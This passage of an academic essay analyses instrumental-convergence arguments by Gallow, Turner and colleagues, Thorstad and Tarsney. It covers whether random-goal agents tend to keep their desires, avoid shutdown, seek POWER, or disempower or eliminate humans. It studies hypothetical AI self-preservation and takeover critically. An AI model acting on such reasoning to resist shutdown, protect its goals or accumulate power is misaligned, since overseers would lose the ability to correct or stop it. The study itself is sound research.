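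The two rules agree much more widely than this. Suppose that Sia's desires stay fixed, she updates her beliefs in the ordinary way, and no predictor has rewarded her in advance. If her plan included an inferior choice at some point she might reach, changing that choice would improve the whole plan, so the best plan contains no such choice. Apart from ties, both rules therefore select the same plan, and any bias is the same size under both. Turner's agents are in this position, since their rewards and discount rate never change.

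### A first step that improves technology

A reader of Gallow's 2023 draft asked whether self-preservation would help with basically every goal except suicide. Gallow replied (in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*) by citing Proposition 3. Under this proposition, for any plan that preserves Sia and any other plan, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is true, but it doesn't answer the question, which also depends on how many plans preserve her. If five plans preserve her and one doesn't, and all six are equally likely to be best, she preserves herself five times out of six.

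Jeremy Gillen, another reader, raised a similar objection. He complained that none of Gallow's models included anything like the actions on Bostrom's list, and suggested a world described by 1,000 numbers that an agent edits over a million steps. The agent could start by improving its technology, which would give its later actions a bigger effect. Gillen thought most random goals would favour taking steps like this early and using the extra power later.

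Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision, not about one model. He was confident only that, given any two plans, Sia was equally likely to prefer either one. He thought two biases would affect power-seeking plans in opposite ways. More plans begin with a step that opens up further choices than with one that doesn't, which favours that step. But the consequences of such plans are harder to predict, and Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

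Gillen answered that Proposition 3 was the wrong tool. Random desires are equally likely to favour a million small edits or one improvement to technology followed by 999,999 amplified edits, but we want to know whether the best sequence of all is likely to begin with the improvement. He proposed applying the 1/*n* test to a menu of *n* first actions. To remove both of Gallow's biases, he then made the world deterministic and kept the number of available actions the same after the improvement. A small edit would change a number by 0.01 and an amplified edit by 0.1.

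Gillen is right about Proposition 3, and Take or Wait is enough to prove it. It is less clear whether his own example shows convergence. In a miniature version, a dial starts at 0 and Sia has three moves. With each move she can raise the dial, lower it or improve her technology, and a second improvement does nothing. If she wants the dial as high as possible, she should improve her technology first, because she can then reach 0.2 instead of 0.03. The same is true if she wants it as low as possible.

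But suppose, as Gallow does, that she values each complete history independently and the values are identically distributed. There are 27 sequences of moves, and 9 of them begin with the improvement. Each of the 27 is equally likely to be best, so she starts with the improvement a third of the time, which is the 1/*n* baseline for three first actions.

Gillen granted that the result would depend "a little" on how we distribute probability over desires, but it depends on this a great deal. Being able to move a dial further is an advantage if Sia's goals have some direction, so that a setting of 0.2 is better than 0.1 for the same reason that 0.1 is better than 0. Under independence, the extra range is worth nothing in itself. This seems a better reason to doubt independence than to doubt that technology is useful, but it means that establishing convergence on technology requires an assumption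 about how the values of different outcomes are related, in addition to counting first moves.

### Keeping one's desires

Gallow's argument that Sia will tend to keep her desires also compares one option with the best of several. Suppose she will choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires to ones that would make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, changing can't help her, because half the time she already prefers *a* and loses nothing by changing, and half the time she prefers *b* and would rather keep her desires.

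She may also care about the change itself, so Gallow considers four worlds: keep and get *a*, keep and get *b*, change and get *a*, change and get *b*. The last won't happen, because her new desires would lead her to *a*. She compares "change and get *a*" with whichever "keep" world she likes better, which is the same choice as Take or Wait with three prizes. If her values for the three worlds are independent and identically distributed, each is her favourite a third of the time, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

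The difference between resolute and sophisticated choice does matter here. A sophisticated Sia takes her future choice of *a* as given. If a resolute Sia can stick to her plan even after her desires change, she can change them and still choose *b*. The fourth world is then reachable again, and she keeps her desires only half the time. So Gallow is right that the size of a bias can differ between the two rules, but the difference arises where desires can change, not in Take or Wait.

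Gallow doesn't claim that the bias against changing one's desires holds in every decision. He imagines that Sia's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but that pushing it makes her want to push the right one instead. To get what she wants now, she has to let her desires change. He also distinguishes not wanting one's desires changed from wanting to keep having them. If Sia dies, her desires end without having changed, so a bias against changing them isn't a bias towards survival.

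Turner's model has no counterpart to this result, because the agent's reward function never changes. The closest we can get is to treat the agent's future self as part of its environment. Changing desires would then lead only to the terminal state "change and get *a*", while keeping them would leave two terminal states within reach. With independent, identically distributed rewards, an agent that maximises average reward would again keep its desires two thirds of the time.

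Rhyss Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality. An agent doesn't violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because once it has given the goal up, it no longer needs to take the means to it.

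If this is right, it undermines the claim that an agent must keep its goals to be rational. It has less force against Gallow's calculation, which concerns the moment before the change. Sia still has her old desires then, and they cover the whole of history, including what happens after she loses them. If she prefers *b* and is indifferent to the change itself, making herself choose *a* has the lower expected utility. To resist this, Southan, Ward and Semler would have to deny that means-rationality requires her to choose the option her present desires rank highest, which is the standard Gallow uses throughout.

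## Chance, shutdown and the step from options to power

In Take or Wait, every plan ends in a known prize, and each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite. In other decisions, some acts leave more to chance than others. Gallow proves in Proposition 4 that if Sia's values for the worlds are independent draws from one normal distribution, then in any grand-world decision, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be her best option.

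### Why random desires favour sure things

Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by its magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities:

‖*P*<sub>A</sub>‖ = √(Σ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*)²), summed over all worlds.

Suppose Sia has three acts to choose from. Two each lead to one particular world for certain, and the third is a gamble that gives four other worlds an equal chance. Each sure act has a magnitude of 1, and the gamble has a magnitude of √(4 × 1/16) = ½. Each sure act is best about 36 per cent of the time, and the gamble about 28 per cent.

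The gamble does worse because its expected utility is an average of four independent values, and high and low values tend to cancel out, not because Sia is averse to risk. The average is usually close to the mean, μ, while the best of three acts is usually well above it. For the same reason, the gamble is worst only 28 per cent of the time and comes second 44 per cent of the time. It still beats either sure act alone half the time, as Proposition 3 requires.

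The bias has limits in both directions. By Proposition 5, in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. An act beats each rival half the time, and it is more likely to beat the others if it beats one, so its chance of beating them all is at least the product of its chances of beating each one. With three acts the minimum is 25 per cent. The gamble's probability approaches this minimum as we spread it over more worlds, because its value is then almost exactly μ and it wins only when both sure acts fall below μ. As in Take or Wait, no act can be best more than half the time, however little it leaves to chance.

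Proposition 4 needs stronger assumptions than Proposition 3. If Sia's values for the gamble's four worlds vary three times as widely as her values for the other two, the gamble becomes the act she is most likely to prefer, at 37 per cent against 31 per cent for each sure act. The proposition also depends on her values for different worlds being independent. If the four worlds differ only in the position of a speck of dust, she will presumably value them almost equally. The gamble is then effectively a sure act, though under Gallow's assumptions it still counts as leaving a lot to chance.

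Gallow doubts that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what she would choose after improving her own mind, so cognitive enhancement seems to leave more to chance. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive may also leave more to chance than ending her life.

### Why Turner's theorems miss this bias

The theorems of Turner and colleagues rank one action above another when the first action's plans include a copy of the second's, with the states relabelled. Relabelling can change which state has which probability, but not the probabilities themselves. So if one plan ends in a single state for certain and another ends in each of four states with probability ¼, neither is a copy of the other.

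A different proof wouldn't help, because "for most" has to hold for every reward function. If only one state carries a reward, four placements of it favour the gamble over a given sure act, and one favours the sure act. If every state but one carries the same reward, the count reverses, with four placements of the worthless state favouring the sure act and one favouring the gamble. Gallow gets a definite answer because he fixes the shape of the distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

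### Pac-Man and Russian roulette

Turner and colleagues' strongest results about shutdown concern agents that maximise average reward. According to Theorem 6.13, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then for most reward functions such an agent is at least as likely to end up in the first set as in the second. The theorem also requires that no other outcome that could be best shares a state with any outcome in the two sets.

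Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay for ever. If agents can reach another such state, they tend not to end up in the given one. This applies both to sitting in the kitchen and to being switched off. But a robot can pass through the kitchen on its way to somewhere better, whereas it can't leave a terminal state, so it has to avoid entering one to avoid ending up there.

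Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the game's rules but vary the reward function, so the agent may not care about the usual score. Going left means immediate death and a "game over" screen that shows the final position. The agent can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going elsewhere, so for most reward functions it doesn't go left.

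Each final position has its own "game over" screen, so some of the outcomes other than immediate death are later deaths. The result is therefore that agents tend to avoid dying immediately, but it doesn't tell us how much they will risk afterwards.

Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards options can even favour risking death. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her plans begin with pulling the trigger, so Gallow concludes that she is much more likely to pull it than to take the safe option.

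A version with at most two pulls has three plans. If each ending is a separate world and Sia's values for the endings are independent draws from one normal distribution, the results are as follows:

| Plan | Endings and their probabilities | How often it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | Safe without playing: 1 | 36% |
| Pull once, then stop | Dead at the first pull: 1/6; safe after one pull: 5/6 | 33% |
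| Pull twice | Dead at the first pull: 1/6; dead at the second: 5/36; alive after both: 25/36 | 31% |

Of Sia's three plans, the safe one is the most likely because it leaves the least to chance. But the other two both begin with a pull, so she starts with a pull about 64 per cent of the time and dies about 15 per cent of the time. Here the bias towards options outweighs the bias against chance.

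Gallow adds that a sophisticated Sia would take the safe option more often than a resolute one. The difference seems to arise because he supposes that the resolute Sia is equally likely to choose any plan. If both maximise expected utility with fixed desires, they choose the same plan here, as they do in Take or Wait.

Turner's theorems don't settle this case, because neither gamble is a copy of the sure outcome. They don't contradict Gallow either, because dying immediately closes off the other outcomes in Pac-Man, whereas the safe option does so in Gallow's game. Gallow's example depends on the rule that playing safe ends the game. Outside such games, staying alive usually leaves more choices open than dying does. The example therefore refutes a general link between options and survival, but doesn't show that the link usually fails.

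### Dreamland and how to count outcomes

Thorstad's Dreamland is a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. It reverses Turner's count without making shutdown more attractive. In the two-room example with uniform rewards, replacing the terminal state with ten such states raises the chance that entering is best from 24 to about 76 per cent.

Teaching agents about Dreamland would do less to make them safe than Thorstad suggests, because he stipulates that nothing an agent does there affects anything outside it. A real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, so an agent that wanted to keep counting might have a reason to protect its supply. Thorstad's point that a sophisticated agent would value Dreamland's similar states similarly does expose a weakness in the counting argument. Turner and colleagues need a reason to think that the many outcomes of staying active differ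 in ways the agent cares about. This is plausible for a wide range of goals, since an active agent can do very different things, but the theorems don't establish it.

Gallow's results also depend on how we describe outcomes, because under Independence every distinction we draw counts as one that Sia cares about. If we split one prize in Take or Wait into ten near-identical prizes that Sia can choose between, she becomes more likely to end up with one of them. If we instead split the result of a sure act into four near-identical worlds that chance decides between, and the other two acts remain sure, the probability that she chooses the split act falls from a third to 28 per cent.

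### What POWER measures

POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, averages the best value an agent can obtain over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal plan collects from state *s* under reward function *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

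Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state has a POWER of ½, because the agent keeps getting one reward and the average reward is ½. An inner state of the right-hand room has a POWER of ⅔, because the agent can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages ⅔.

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. One move leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and another to a state with a POWER of ⅔, yet the first is optimal with probability only ⅓. The same numbers arise if an agent can settle in a kitchen, a hall or a study, and one-way doors lead from the kitchen to the hall and from the hall to the study. The agent can start by entering the kitchen or the hall. It can reach all three rooms from the kitchen but only two from the hall, so the kitchen has more POWER. But if its favourite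 room is the hall or the study, going through the kitchen is a detour. In the limit as γ approaches 1, entering the kitchen is therefore optimal only when the kitchen is the favourite, which happens a third of the time.

This can happen because the two moves lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. At a fork where the sets don't overlap and one contains a copy of the other, the larger set tends to be optimal for average-reward agents and to offer them more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

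Gallow also argues that a bias towards options isn't a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. More options take longer to think through, and having more than others can cause resentment and competition. In his roulette game, with uniform rewards and an average-reward agent, the safe option leads to a POWER of ½, while pulling the trigger leads to about 0.63 on average, even with the one-in-six chance of death included. Pulling the trigger therefore counts as seeking power by Turner's definition, though few people would describe it that way.

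POWER also depends on which goals we average over. If we are certain that only the terminal state gives a reward, that state has the most POWER. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent could therefore seek power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best.

### From options to resources and catastrophe

Turner and colleagues suspect that designers couldn't rely on switching off a misbehaving agent, because agents that maximise average reward would generally prevent shutdown if they could. They then extrapolate, conjecturing that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorems don't establish this, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

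The natural argument for the conjecture is that humans could interfere with Sia, so she would have more options without them. Gallow replies that a future without humans might contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force more decisions on us. But if humans keep making Sia choose between things she could have had anyway, they increase the number of plans she can choose from but not the number of states she can reach. The reply is therefore stronger in Gallow's model, where each history counts separately, than in Turner's.

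A reader of Gallow's draft suggested that the bias against chance would also favour eliminating other agents, because the world would become more predictable. Gallow answered that the bias depends on how predictable the whole of history is, including the attempt. A plan to eliminate humans might depend at every stage on how they respond, and people may be less predictable when something is trying to kill them. The reader replied that many agents behave predictably and that having fewer of them would still make the world easier to control. Neither had a model that could settle this. Gallow also stressed that even a bias towards elimination would not necessarily make elimination likely.

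Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger premise than instrumental convergence. The premise is that many agents would pursue something like power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad himself pursues resources in a modest way, since he hopes to be paid every month, but very few people seek total control over everyone else. He takes the shutdown results to bear mainly on a later step in the argument. They suggest that an agent with dangerous aims would resist being switched off, but they don't show that an agent would have such aims.

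This objection is right about what the theorems prove, but it may understate how much shutdown matters. An agent with only slightly harmful aims could do a great deal of damage if nobody could stop it. Thorstad accepts that the stronger premise would follow if agents thought they had to disempower humanity completely to avoid shutdown, but Turner and colleagues don't argue that agents would think this.

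### When power-seeking can be predicted

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the thesis survives these criticisms. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent's goals are random, but the values they assign to different outcomes need not be independent. Any assignment of values must be as likely as its permutations, no range of values may have probability zero, and it must be almost certain that the agent cares about something.

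If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Tarsney uses this to defend survival as a convergent goal. With some idealisation, an agent that stays alive could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died, so survival offers everything death does and usually more. Gallow could object that being dead and being alive but idle are different worlds, and that Sia may care which one she is in. In a grand-world decision, no outcome can follow from two different acts, so one act's lotteries never include another's. We can then compare them only after relabelling the outcomes, which generally shows only that the act with the larger set of lotteries is at least as likely to be chosen.

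Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½ and leave the rest at ⅙ each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, which guarantees success, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a ½ chance of getting that outcome instead of ⅓. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent will probably choose.

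The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and most agents would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or they had to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

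Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others. If friends would each go along with whatever pizza anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different things and won't defer, one person's power to get a topping depends on the others being unable to prevent it.
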